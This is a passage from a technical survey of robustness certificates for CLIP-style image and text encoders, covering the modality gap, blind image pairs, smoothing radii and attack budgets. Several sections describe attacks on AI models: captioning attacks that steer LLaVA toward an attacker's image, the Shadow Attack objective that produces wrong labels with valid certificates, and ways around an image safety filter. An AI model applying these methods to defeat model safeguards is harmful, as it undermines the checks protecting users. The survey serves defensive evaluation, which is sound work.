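Correct proofs about wrong answers also occur without any such construction. In the COCO retrieval test by Xia and colleagues, CLIP ranked a wrong caption first for 44% of the unattacked photographs, and a bound on the embedding applies to those photographs too. A certificate for the top result involves the texts, but after a half-turn it would prove that a wrong text stays in first place, so someone has to supply the right answer from outside the model.

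### The gap between images and texts

Real encoders place images and texts in different regions. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) embedded 5,000 COCO photographs and their captions with CLIP. The distance between the average image vector and the average text vector, which they call the modality gap, was 0.82. They report an average cosine similarity of 0.47 between different photographs and 0.51 between different captions.

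If those averages describe the same embeddings as the distance, they also determine how similar a photograph is to an unrelated caption. Let $\mu_I$ and $\mu_T$ be the average image and text vectors. The squared length of $\mu_I$ is almost exactly the average similarity between two photographs, and likewise for $\mu_T$ and captions, so

$$0.82^2=0.47+0.51-2\,\mu_I\cdot\mu_T$$

This gives $\mu_I\cdot\mu_T=0.15$. A photograph is about three times as similar to an unrelated photograph as to an unrelated caption. Since even correct captions rarely score much above 0.3, a search engine that stored photographs and captions together would tend to list unrelated photographs ahead of the right caption.

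Embeddings can have the right meaning despite the gap. Adding one fixed vector c to every image embedding changes each image's dot product with a text t by the same amount, c·t, so a search for images that match t returns them in the same order. Liang and colleagues found that widening the gap can improve CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, and they do not claim that a model without a gap would be better. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites two studies in which narrowing the gap after training could make results worse. A certifier should therefore judge agreement with texts by rankings and margins rather than by the distance between the two regions.

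The gap also exists before any robustness training. Liang and colleagues found that an untrained network's outputs lie in a narrow cone. In a ResNet with random weights, the average similarity between two embeddings was 0.99. Initialising one network 25 times produced 25 different cones from the same data, so two untrained encoders start out apart even on identical inputs. Contrastive training then keeps them apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes more of the gap to the training loss, because a gap remained after training in an idealised setting that removed the other proposed causes. Newer encoders have not eliminated it, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes it as pronounced in many CLIP-like models.

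### Different pictures with nearly the same embedding

Excessive invariance is harder to repair than a gap or a rotation. If two pictures have exactly the same embedding, every text is equally similar to both, and no change to the text encoder can separate them.

Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched ImageNet and another large photograph collection for pairs that come close to this. They kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. They wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these "CLIP-blind pairs", such as whether a dog faces left or right, and people answered 95.7% correctly.

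A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of 0.316. A certificate that accepts any similarity of at least 0.95 would therefore let an attack move a photograph's embedding as far from the original as the embedding of a visibly different picture.

Tong and colleagues built a second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, to test image–text agreement directly. It has 15 pairs of pictures for each of nine visual patterns, including direction, number, colour and viewpoint. Each pair comes with two short descriptions, and the encoder gets credit only if it matches both pictures to the right descriptions. Guessing independently for each picture would score 25% on average. An encoder that gives both pictures the same description gets no credit for that pair, which is how real encoders can score below chance.

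The last column of the table comes from *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026). Its method uses the image embedding to steer a frozen image generator and retrains the encoder so that the generator can reconstruct each picture and distinguish it from others.

| Image–text encoder | ImageNet accuracy | MMVP-VLM score | Score after 2026 retraining |
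|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L, 224 pixels | 75.5% | 19.3% | 33.3% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L, 336 pixels | 76.6% | 20.0% | 31.1% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L | 79.2% | 23.7% | 32.6% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-H | 80.6% | 25.2% | 37.8% |
| SigLIP, 224 pixels | 82.0% | 37.8% | 43.0% |
| SigLIP, 384 pixels | 83.1% | 37.0% | 42.2% |
| EVA02, 5 billion parameters | 82.0% | 33.3% | – |
| DFN ViT-H, 224 pixels | 83.4% | 39.3% | – |
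| DFN ViT-H, 378 pixels | 84.4% | 34.8% | – |

The comparison is somewhat biased against OpenAI's CLIP, because Tong and colleagues used one of its versions to choose the original pairs. But the other encoders also failed on most pairs. The two DFN models show that higher ImageNet accuracy did not guarantee a better score.

Retraining helped unevenly. For the first model in the table, it raised the score on colour and appearance from 53% to 73% and on viewpoint from 13% to 47%. Direction stayed at 13%, and position and relations fell from 13% to 7%, a difference of one pair out of the 15 tested for each pattern. In *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs fewer resources. It reached 24.2% on the larger OpenAI model, compared with 19.0% for a rival method. The encoders retrained in both 2026 papers are older ones, so the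 scores don't show how well the newest, such as SigLIP 2, would do.

An encoder that perceives detail better may still not use the whole image. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) found that recent CLIP variants are still biased toward the centre of the image. A test that changes only the main object could miss that an encoder is insensitive to objects near the edge.

These weaknesses carry over to systems that use the embeddings. Tong and colleagues found that CLIP's scores on the nine patterns had correlations above 0.7 with those of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two vision-language models built on its image encoder. Nine patterns is a small sample, but the result suggests that the language model often cannot recover information that the image encoder leaves out.

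### Searching for equal outputs

Ready-made pairs show only the failures that a photograph collection contains. A search can construct others. Jacobsen and colleagues, for example, constructed images that look different but receive identical class probabilities. Their definition of an invariance failure also applies to the output of any layer, so it covers embeddings.

They also ran their search on a task where the right answer is known exactly. Each point lies on one of two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10, and the network has to identify which one. It reached 100% accuracy, yet they found directions in which a point could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. They rule out too little training data as the cause. A second classifier, trained only on the values that the network did not use for its decision, did not have the same failure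 in those directions, so the missing information was still present in those values.

Jacobsen and colleagues' remedy is to train the second classifier to predict the label from the unused values while training the main network to make that prediction fail. This forces the label information into the values that decide the class. They prove that, under stated assumptions about how the inputs may change, those values keep all of it. The method requires a list of the labels that matter. An encoder for unrestricted text has no such list, so its designer would have to decide which differences between pictures the embedding must keep.

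These experiments used classifiers. The closest evidence for CLIP comes from Salvatore and colleagues, whose search produced noise pictures that CLIP matches to a text. They did not look for two recognisable pictures with equal embeddings.

### What robust training preserves and what it adds

All the failures above occur in encoders without robustness training. Testing whether such training adds more failures requires comparing the robust encoder with the original on the same unattacked pairs.

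Two common ways of training a robust CLIP image encoder, TeCoA and FARE, differ in what they use as the reference. Both search for the most damaging perturbation δ of each training image and then adjust the encoder to reduce the damage. TeCoA measures damage by the similarity to class descriptions:

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left[-\log\frac{\exp\big(f(x+\delta)\cdot t_y/\tau\big)}{\sum_k\exp\big(f(x+\delta)\cdot t_k/\tau\big)}\right]$$

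Here $t_y$ is the text embedding for the correct class and the $t_k$ are those for all the classes. FARE measures damage by the distance from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image, $f_0(x)$:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\big\|^2$$

TeCoA's loss penalizes the half-turn because it includes texts, and FARE's does because $f_0$ stays fixed. A loss that compared $f(x + δ)$ only with $f(x)$, the new encoder's own clean embedding, would not penalize it, and a constant encoder would minimize that loss.

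FARE doesn't use the texts, but it still preserves agreement with them. Since δ = 0 is one of the permitted perturbations, a loss of at most r² means that the clean embedding has moved by at most r. Its similarity to any text embedding of length 1 can then change by at most r. The correct text still ranks first as long as r is smaller than the distance to the boundary with its nearest competitor. That distance was 0.257 in the earlier ImageBind example, but only 0.045 (2.6 degrees) in the example with two similar captions. A small drift can therefore leave classification unchanged but make the wrong caption rank first.

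TeCoA's loss depends only on the classes in its training set. It does not reward separating a sleeping dog from a running one if both have the label "dog", and it may push their embeddings together by moving both closer to the class text. So TeCoA can improve clean accuracy on its training classes while weakening agreement with other descriptions. Evaluating it on those classes will overstate how well it works for open-ended search. FARE does not have this bias, but it also has no labels to correct CLIP's mistakes, and it pulls CLIP-blind pairs toward their original, nearly equal embeddings. Its clean accuracy will usually stay close to CLIP's only if the drift is small.

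That the choice of loss affects agreement with texts is clear even when no attack is involved. Wang and colleagues retrained a CLIP image encoder with its ordinary contrastive loss and measured zero-shot accuracy on 12 datasets. With the temperature τ at 0.07, accuracy fell from 61.8% to 57.9%, and at 0.01 it rose to 62.9%. They explain this through the pull that each mismatched text exerts in training, which is at most

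$$\frac1\tau\exp\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right)$$

where Δ is the correct text's lead. For a lead of 0.2, the limit is 0.82 at the higher temperature and 0.0000002 at the lower one. The lower temperature leaves pairs that CLIP already matches well almost untouched and concentrates on the difficult ones. TeCoA has a temperature too, but Wang and colleagues did not train on attacked images, so their figures can't be transferred to it.

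Average accuracy doesn't show which matches training has changed. If the original encoder matches 700 of 1,000 pairs correctly and the robust one matches 650, training may have broken 50 correct matches and fixed none, or broken 150 and fixed 100. A certifier should count the pairs that both encoders get wrong, which are inherited errors, separately from those that only the robust one gets wrong. The same comparison works for Feature-Space Smoothing, which also uses the original clean embedding as its reference. It therefore inherits CLIP's errors, and any new ones come from the noise, the denoiser or the mapper.

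### Comparing two kinds of movement

A stable encoder should still respond to changes in meaning. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, turns this into a test for text encoders. For a text x, the certifier lists some edits that preserve the meaning, $G_{\text{inv}}$, and some that change it, $G_{\text{sig}}$. With E as the encoder, the test compares the largest movement in the first list with the smallest in the second:

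$$R_{\text{inv}}^2=\max_{x'\in G_{\text{inv}}}\|E(x')-E(x)\|^2,\qquad R_{\text{sig}}^2=\min_{x'\in G_{\text{sig}}}\|E(x')-E(x)\|^2$$

The encoder passes at x if $\Delta^2=R_{\text{sig}}^2-R_{\text{inv}}^2$ is positive. A constant encoder fails because both terms are zero.

Take the sentence "The museum bought the painting in 1990." The similarities below are invented, and the squared distance is 2 − 2cos.

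| Edited sentence | Meaning | Cosine similarity | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1990, the museum bought the painting. | same | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| The painting was purchased by the museum in 1990. | same | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| The museum bought the painting in 1890. | different | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| The museum did not buy the painting in 1990. | different | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| The theatre bought the painting in 1990. | different | 0.75 | 0.50 |

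Here $R_{\text{inv}}^2$ is 0.30 and $R_{\text{sig}}^2$ is 0.14, so Δ² is −0.16. The encoder fails because a wrong date moves the embedding less than a harmless change of wording. If the certifier had listed only the first sentence as a harmless edit, Δ² would be 0.06 and the encoder would pass. Adding edits to either list can never raise Δ², so one failure is conclusive if the edits are labelled correctly, but a pass may just mean that the lists were short.

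Koomullil also proves that a harmless edit from the list changes the text's similarity to any stored document by at most $R_{\text{inv}}$. In the example, this bound is √0.30 ≈ 0.55, which is too large to protect most searches from such edits.

In Koomullil's main experiment, GPT-5 wrote 25 harmless and 15 meaning-changing edits for each of 209 short questions, and three other language models checked the edits. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large passed on 29.7% of the questions and an openly available encoder passed on 19.6%. Koomullil had set the pass marks beforehand at 80% and 60%. The table shows how text-embedding-3-large did when the test included only one kind of harmless edit and one kind of meaning-changing edit.

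| Harmless edit | Change of meaning | Questions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing, capitals or punctuation | different person, place or thing | 96.7% |
| Synonyms | different person, place or thing | 91.3% |
| Full paraphrase | different person, place or thing | 84.7% |
| Spacing, capitals or punctuation | negation | 86.5% |
| Synonyms | negation | 83.6% |
| Reordering | one changed attribute | 45.5% |
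| Full paraphrase | one changed attribute | 45.0% |

He chose these combinations after seeing the overall result, so they are useful mainly for planning further tests. They fit his explanation that the encoders respond strongly to surface form, since a negation may add one word to a short question while a good paraphrase replaces half of it.

On 64 longer paragraphs, the two encoders passed 64 and 63 times, but the generated edits may have changed more than intended. The typical Δ² for OpenAI's encoder was 0.39, so even the mildest change of meaning must have lowered the similarity to about 0.8 or less, which is a large drop for one altered detail in a paragraph of about 110 tokens. Someone should read the edits before relying on the result. The checkers were also all language models, so people might not agree with their judgments even where the models agreed with each other.

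Passing the test does not make retrieval stable either. On the long paragraphs, a harmless paraphrase still changed the set of top ten results in 63% of cases for OpenAI's encoder and 73% for the other encoder. The test compares one movement of the embedding with another and does not measure how close the competing documents are.

### Testing images against altered captions

Koomullil's test can be applied to an image encoder by editing pictures instead of sentences, but it would still miss the rotation. Rotating all the embeddings in one modality together doesn't change the distances between them, so $R_{\text{inv}}$ and $R_{\text{sig}}$ stay the same.

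To detect the rotation, the test has to compare images with texts. For an image x, let $T^+$ be a list of true descriptions and $T^-$ a list of false ones. The two-sided condition becomes

$$\min_{t\in T^+}\cos\big(f_I(x),f_T(t)\big)\;>\;\max_{t\in T^-}\cos\big(f_I(x),f_T(t)\big)$$

Suppose a photograph of a dog chasing a cat has similarity 0.31 to "a dog chases a cat" and 0.28 to "a cat runs from a dog". If "a cat chases a dog" scores 0.30, the encoder fails, because a false sentence with the original words scores higher than a true one with different words. An ordinary retrieval test would count this as a success, because "a dog chases a cat" still ranks first. Adding "no dog is chasing a cat" to $T^-$ would test negation in the same way.

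The test also needs a second photograph that reverses the answer, here a cat chasing a dog. A constant image encoder might rank the right sentence first for one photograph, but it would give the same ranking for the other and fail. MMVP-VLM requires both matches to be correct for a similar reason. NegCLIP, which *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* discusses, trains on difficult mismatches like these. An evaluation of a model trained this way should include kinds of edit that the training did not.

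### Embedding error in verified text filters

Work on language models offers a way to measure wrong meanings inside a region that a proof covers. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied small classifiers that decide whether a chatbot should reveal that it is a machine or decline to give medical advice. For each training question, they generated variants with typos, changed words and rephrasings, drew a box around their embeddings, and tried to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label.

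Such a proof can succeed even if the box contains a question that deserves the other label. For example, a language model rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the speaker is human. Casadio and colleagues define embedding error as the share of boxes that contain at least one sentence embedding of the wrong class:

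$$\mathcal F=\frac1l\sum_{i=1}^{l}\mathbf 1\big[V\cap S_i\neq\varnothing\big]$$

The $S_i$ are the l boxes, V is the set of embeddings of wrong-class test sentences, and the bracket equals 1 when $S_i$ and V overlap.

The highest count of boxes containing a wrong sentence was 3 of 3,400 (0.09%), for the questions about being a machine. No medical box contained one. However, the count changed with the classifier even when the boxes stayed the same, which suggests that the count includes only boxes that passed verification. In the worst case, about 22% of the boxes (roughly 744) had passed, so the error rate among verified boxes would be closer to 0.4%.

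The embedding error can also be low because the boxes are small. A box that contains only its own training sentence has no embedding error but is of little use. In the same worst case, the verified boxes contained 21.7% of the harmless variants, compared with 70.6% for the best medical model. One of the other models had zero error, but its verified boxes contained only 0.3% of the variants. Casadio and colleagues therefore recommend reporting coverage along with the error. A similar measure for images would count the certified balls that contain a picture people place in another class, but someone would have to search for those pictures because random samples rarely find them.

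### What a finite list of edits leaves uncovered

Every test in this section depends on someone labelling the edits correctly. Two people checked 290 of Casadio and colleagues' variants and judged that 70% to 88% of the language model's rephrasings kept the original label, depending on the person and the dataset. Their agreement on individual sentences was low. So an encoder can fail a two-sided test because the list contains a bad paraphrase.

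Filtering the list by cosine similarity, as Casadio and colleagues tried, removes some bad paraphrases. But it also removes good ones that the encoder places too far away, which are the failures a two-sided test should find. An automatic filter should at least use a different encoder from the one under test.

Even a perfect list is finite. It may contain a negation and a changed date but not both together, and it can't contain every way to describe a photograph. Passing 64 out of 64 tests is still statistically compatible with a failure rate of about 5% on similar paragraphs. That estimate assumes the paragraphs are chosen at random, but an attacker would look for the ones that fail.

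For images, a certificate can extend each tested example to a small region around it. Suppose it guarantees that no perturbation within the certified radius moves the embedding of any edited picture by more than m. The largest harmless movement is then at most $R_{\text{inv}}+m$ and the smallest meaningful one at least $R_{\text{sig}}-m$, so the encoder passes throughout all the certified balls if

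$$R_{\text{sig}}-R_{\text{inv}}>2m$$

For example, if the movements are 0.9 and 0.3, m must be below 0.3. This covers infinitely many pictures, but each is close to one that someone chose to include, and it assumes that a picture's meaning doesn't change within the radius.

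## Comparing certified radii with the budgets of real attacks

A certificate guarantees robustness to a real attack only if the attack's perturbations lie within the certified radius. Checking this requires converting between norms, because certificates for encoders mostly give ℓ2 radii while published attacks mostly use ℓ∞ budgets.

### Putting radii and attacks on one scale

On a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has n = 150,528 values, shifting every value by k brightness steps gives an ℓ2 norm of

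$$\frac{k}{255}\sqrt n\approx 1.52\,k$$

Dividing a radius by 1.52 therefore gives the largest uniform shift it covers, in steps. A radius of 0.5 covers a uniform shift of a third of a step. Image files normally store only whole steps, so an attacker who stays within this radius can shift about 16,000 values (11% of the image's values) by one step, or 63 values by 16 steps.

The table puts three average radii from Xia and colleagues on the same scale as full-budget attacks and the ImageNet object replacements of Tramèr and colleagues.

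| Radius or change | ℓ2 norm | Brightness steps, if spread over all values |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, first-ranked COCO caption (σ = 0.25) | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| CLIP, embedding similarity above 0.5 (σ = 0.5) | 0.455 | 0.30 |
| CLIP, label among 50 ImageNet classes (σ = 0.5) | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Largest attack at 1/255 | 1.52 | 1 |
| Largest attack at 8/255 | 12.2 | 8 |
| Goldfinch replaced by a pineapple | 19 | 12.5 |
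| Hermit crab replaced by a strawberry | 22 | 14.5 |
| Largest attack at 16/255 | 24.3 | 16 |

All three radii are smaller than the norm of a full one-step attack, and one step was enough to make ImageBind rank a false label first for 93% of photographs, so the published radii are too small for security. To cover every attack at 16/255, the radius for CLIP's embedding would have to be 53 times as large, and the ball would then include images with different meanings, such as the pineapple and the strawberry.

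This comparison assumes images of equal size. Doubling an image's width and height repeats each change in four pixels, which doubles the ℓ2 norm and leaves the ℓ∞ norm unchanged. If Tramèr and colleagues had measured the replacements at 299 × 299 pixels, another common size for ImageNet models, the same changes would have ℓ2 norms of about 14 and 16 at 224 × 224, and the ball of radius 24.3 would still contain them.

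An ℓ2 certificate could in principle exclude the faintest illusions without merging the goldfinch and the pineapple. Keeping the radius below half the distance between them allows a radius of up to 9.5, or six brightness steps. For the 20 × 20 pixel object at distance 10.4, the same rule allows only three steps.

### Why more noise does not close the gap

A smoothed classifier's radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), and estimating p from a finite sample limits how large Φ⁻¹(p) can be. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident only that p exceeds 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. A radius of 24.3 therefore needs a noise level σ of 6.4, more than six times the difference between black and white. With that much noise, averaging a block of 50 × 50 pixels would still leave a typical error of 0.13 in each colour, so only large, coarse shapes would remain recognisable. The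 cosine bound needs even more noise, because a threshold of 0.5 subtracts 0.674 from Φ⁻¹(S).

A different shape of noise does not help if every value still gets independent noise of the same standard deviation s. Suppose the attacker shifts every value up or down by ε. A network could add up all the values, counting those the attacker lowers as negative. The attack changes this sum by nε, while the noise typically changes it by only $\sqrt n\,s$, because independent errors partly cancel. To keep the majority from flipping, the noise has to satisfy approximately

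$$s\;\ge\;\frac{\sqrt n\,\varepsilon}{\Phi^{-1}(p)}$$

which is the Gaussian requirement again. Real encoders do not compute such a sum, but the smoothing proof uses only the average output under noise, so it has to allow for a network that does. The noise needed for a fixed ℓ∞ budget therefore grows with the square root of the number of values, although a larger picture also gives the encoder more pixels over which to average the noise.

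Some of the shortfall comes from the proof, not the encoder. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) compares noise-based certificates, which use only averages under random noise, with the "perfect" certificate, which gives the true worst case for the same smoothed classifier. The difference between them is how much the proof underestimates robustness. Attacks give a rough estimate of this difference.

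### Smoothed encoders under attack

Xia and colleagues attacked their smoothed encoders at σ = 0.5 with projected gradient descent (PGD) and with APGD, a version that adjusts its step size as it runs. They designed both attacks to make the attacked embedding as different as possible from the clean one. The table gives the percentage of images whose attacked embedding kept a similarity above 0.5 to the clean embedding at each ℓ2 budget.

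| Encoder | Attack | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 79.8% | 34.2% |
| CLIP | APGD | 100% | 100% | 98.0% | 58.2% | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| SigLIP 2 | APGD | 100% | 100% | 97.0% | 45.8% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| EVA-CLIP | APGD | 92.2% | 57.2% | 30.2% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

For CLIP, the certificate covers 37% of images at a budget of 0.5 and 0.8% at 0.75, yet the APGD attack failed on every image at a budget of 1. If APGD is close to the strongest possible attack, the certified radius of a typical image is less than half its true robust radius.

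At larger budgets, the result depends heavily on the attack. CLIP appears to withstand a budget of 8 on 80% of images when tested with PGD alone, but on only 5% when tested with APGD. A norm of 8 corresponds to about five brightness steps, which is well within the range of published illusion attacks.

The classification results are harder to explain. With the extra layer trained for 50 ImageNet classes, CLIP's accuracy under APGD fell only from 86.8% at a budget of 0.5 to 86.2% at 16, even though almost no embedding kept a similarity above 0.5 at the larger budget. The attack was designed to move the embedding rather than change the label, so it may have moved the embedding mostly in directions that the extra layer ignores. An attack on the label would be a better test.

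Whether these percentages can be trusted depends on how the attacker handled the noise. A smoothed embedding is an average over noisy copies, and so is its gradient. The gradient from a single copy contains a large random part, so a proper attack averages over many copies at every step. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) used 400 copies per step for 300 steps against smoothed classifiers. Xia and colleagues gave their attacks full access to the denoiser, mapper and encoder, but do not mention averaging over the noise. If the attacks did not do so, stronger ones probably exist and the percentages are too high.

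The noise level that gives the best certificate may also be a poor choice for defence. *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) tested smoothed classifiers against attackers who could only submit queries. The settings that gave high certified robustness differed greatly from those that stopped the attacks while preserving accuracy.

### Captions from a smoothed encoder

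Xia and colleagues also put smoothed encoders into LLaVA-1.5, which describes images. They perturbed 100 images by up to 16/255 with attacks meant to make LLaVA describe a different image chosen by the attacker. The smoothed encoders averaged 8 noisy copies at σ = 0.25. For comparison, they tested TeCoA and FARE, the CLIP encoders trained on perturbed images. In the table, "correct" means the caption was close enough to the original LLaVA's caption for the clean image, and "target" means it resembled the caption for the attacker's image.

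| Encoder in LLaVA | Correct, no attack | M-Attack: correct | M-Attack: target | FOA: correct | FOA: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 1% | 93% | 1% | 94% |
| Original, smoothed | 92% | 63% | 3% | 65% | 6% |
| FARE | 85% | 44% | 24% | 19% | 51% |
| FARE, smoothed | 85% | 64% | 10% | 43% | 14% |
| TeCoA | 76% | 51% | 16% | 21% | 37% |
| TeCoA, smoothed | 75% | 61% | 17% | 39% | 10% |

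Smoothing cut the success of M-Attack on the original encoder from 93% to 3%, but the certificate does not explain this drop. An attack at 16/255 can have an ℓ2 norm of 24.3, about 90 times smoothed CLIP's average certified radius at this noise level. The theorem also covers the exact average, not an average of 8 copies, and does not bound the words LLaVA produces from the embedding.

There are also signs that these attacks were far from the worst case. In a classification test with LLaVA, averaging 8 noisy copies without the denoiser or mapper already cut M-Attack's success from 78% to 0.8%. The noise may have disrupted perturbations that the attacker had computed without it. In the captioning test, the attacked embeddings also kept an average similarity of 0.59 to the clean ones, whereas APGD pushed nearly all CLIP embeddings below 0.5 with a norm of 16 and twice as much noise. This comparison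 is rough because the captioning attacks tried to move embeddings toward a target instead of as far as possible. When the budget doubled to 32/255, FOA's success in the classification test rose from 0.2% to 24%.

The comparison with FARE and TeCoA may favour smoothing in two ways. First, the defence in FARE and TeCoA is entirely in the encoder's weights, so an ordinary gradient attack already takes it into account, while an attack on a smoothed encoder has to be adapted to the noise. Second, the scoring compares captions with the original LLaVA's, so it penalizes a retrained encoder for a good caption with different content. However, smoothing did preserve usefulness better on multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy without an attack was 54% for both the original and the smoothed encoder, 49% for FARE and 38% for TeCoA.

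Across encoders, higher cosine similarity did not mean lower risk. Under FOA, TeCoA's attacked embeddings had an average similarity of 0.67 to its clean ones, compared with 0.59 for the smoothed original encoder, but the target caption appeared in 37% of cases with TeCoA and 6% with the smoothed original. Xia and colleagues attribute this to retraining, which shifts the embeddings away from those LLaVA was trained on.

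### Cleaning the image with a generative model

Akbarian and colleagues leave the encoder unchanged and clean the image first by passing it through a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it with some randomness. They do this ten times and take a majority vote over the results.

They tested the defence on the illusion images that Zhang and colleagues released for ImageBind. A single pass raised the similarity between attacked and clean embeddings from 0.11 to 0.82. When a generator made new pictures from the embeddings, ten passes and a vote cut the share of pictures with the attacker's label in first place from 62% to 0%, and in the top five from 90% to 2%. The correct label came first for 43% of pictures, about the same as for unattacked images without the defence (42%) and better than with the best earlier defence in the comparison (32%).

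The released images contain perturbations computed against ImageBind alone. An attacker who knows about the VAE can compute gradients through both networks and average over the VAE's randomness. Attacks like this have defeated earlier defences that clean the input, so the 0% applies only to attackers who do not know about the VAE.

### Changes outside the certified set

Some changes that people would call small are far outside every published radius. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by the full range, which gives a norm of 1.73. A sticker of 20 × 20 pixels that changes each value by 0.5 has a norm of 17.3. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel hardly alters its appearance, but if the picture has a vertical edge 200 pixels high with a brightness difference of 0.5, the move changes 600 values along that edge by 0.5. This gives a norm of 12.2, as large as that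 of a full attack at 8/255. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that ordinary norm-based certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts.

An attacker can also photograph or generate a new image whose embedding lands where they want it. This attack has no distance to compare with a certified radius, because there is no original image to measure from. The certifier can still compute a radius around the new image, but that radius doesn't indicate why someone made the image.

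### Valid certificates for wrong answers

Attackers can also produce images that get a wrong label together with a valid certificate. Ghiasi and colleagues do this with the Shadow Attack, which gives up on a small norm and keeps the change inconspicuous by other means. For an image x and a wrong label y, it looks for the perturbation δ that minimizes

$$\mathbb E_\eta\big[L(x+\delta+\eta,\,y)\big]+\lambda_c C(\delta)+\lambda_{tv}TV(\delta)+\lambda_s D(\delta)$$

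The first term is the classification loss for the wrong label, averaged over noisy copies, so the attack makes the classifier assign that label to nearly all of them. C penalizes an overall change of colour, TV penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, and D penalizes different changes to red, green and blue. The λ's are weights. The result looks like a soft change in lighting. One example made a smoothed classifier label a black swan as a hook.

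| Data | σ | Average radius, natural images | Average radius, Shadow Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that their attack images have larger radii on average than natural images. Their figures support this for CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the attack images had clearly smaller radii at the two higher noise levels. In those cases, a small radius may be weak evidence of an attack, but a filter that rejected images with small radii would also reject many natural images.

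These certificates are all correct. No change to the black swan picture within the certified radius will alter the label "hook", and the original photograph lies outside that radius.

The same thing can happen with an embedding. Suppose an illusion's embedding has similarity 0.6 to a false text, and its noisy copies have an average similarity of 0.92 to that embedding. At σ = 0.25, the illusion's certified radius is 0.27, the same as that of the genuine photograph in the earlier worked example. An attacker can work toward this by maximizing the noisy copies' average similarity to the false text.

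Certificates can help an attacker. If a system publishes a certified radius for an image, the attacker knows that no perturbation within that radius changes the label and can start searching at its edge. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) built an attack that does this. The attack found the smallest perturbation 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median norm by more than 10%. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. A supplier can still publish statistics over a test set.

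### Certificates that cover only part of a system

Espresso is a filter for images that a text-to-image generator has made. Das, Duddu and colleagues (2024), in *Espresso*, compare each image's CLIP embedding with one text for an unwanted concept, such as "violence", and one for an acceptable counterpart, such as "peaceful". Let z be the embedding before scaling to length 1, g the filter's confidence that the content is unwanted, and Γ the confidence above which it blocks the image. They prove that the image stays blocked if an attacker adds any vector δ to z with

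$$\|\delta\|\;\le\;\left(1-\frac{k}{k+2\,|g-\Gamma|}\right)\|z\|$$

where k is the factor by which CLIP multiplies similarities, normally 100. With Γ = 0.5, the bracket cannot exceed 0.01, however confident the filter is. The embeddings had an average length of 17, and the certified change was below 0.15 for every concept, which turns the embedding by only half a degree. Das and colleagues call the bound loose, because embeddings of acceptable and unacceptable images were at least 7 apart.

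The larger limitation is that the bound only covers changes measured in the embedding. Das and colleagues point out that a real attacker, who can only write prompts, is weaker than one who edits embeddings directly. But a new prompt can produce an entirely different image, whose embedding may be much more than 0.15 away. Deriving an image radius from this bound would require a separate limit on how far a change in pixels can move the encoder's embedding.

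Certificates for vision-language models have the opposite problem, because the output is free text and almost every noisy copy of an image can produce a different sentence. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) solve this by sorting the answers into two classes. They feed noisy copies of an image to LLaVA 1.6 with a fixed prompt, and a second language model, Gemma 2, labels each answer harmful or harmless. The usual smoothing formula then certifies the majority label. The certificate covers changes to the image but not to the prompt, and it does not guarantee any particular answer.

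The judge makes mistakes. If it is wrong with probability e in both directions, and q is a lower bound on the share of answers it calls harmless, the true share of harmless answers is at least

$$p=\frac{q-e}{1-2e}$$

When q is above one half, p is at least q, so Seferis and colleagues conclude that q is safe to use even if e is unknown. This depends on the errors being equally common in both directions. Suppose the judge never misjudges a harmless answer but calls 30% of harmful ones harmless. If only 43% of the answers are harmless, it will call 60% harmless, and the certificate will be computed for a harmless majority even though most answers are harmful.

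The procedure is relatively fast because the copies can run in parallel. On four A100 graphics cards, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds. The radius from 100 copies was about half the radius from 10,000. But even if all 10,000 copies get the same verdict at σ = 0.5, the radius is only 1.6, which is about the size of changing every pixel in a 224 × 224 image by one brightness step.

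### A checklist for judging a certificate

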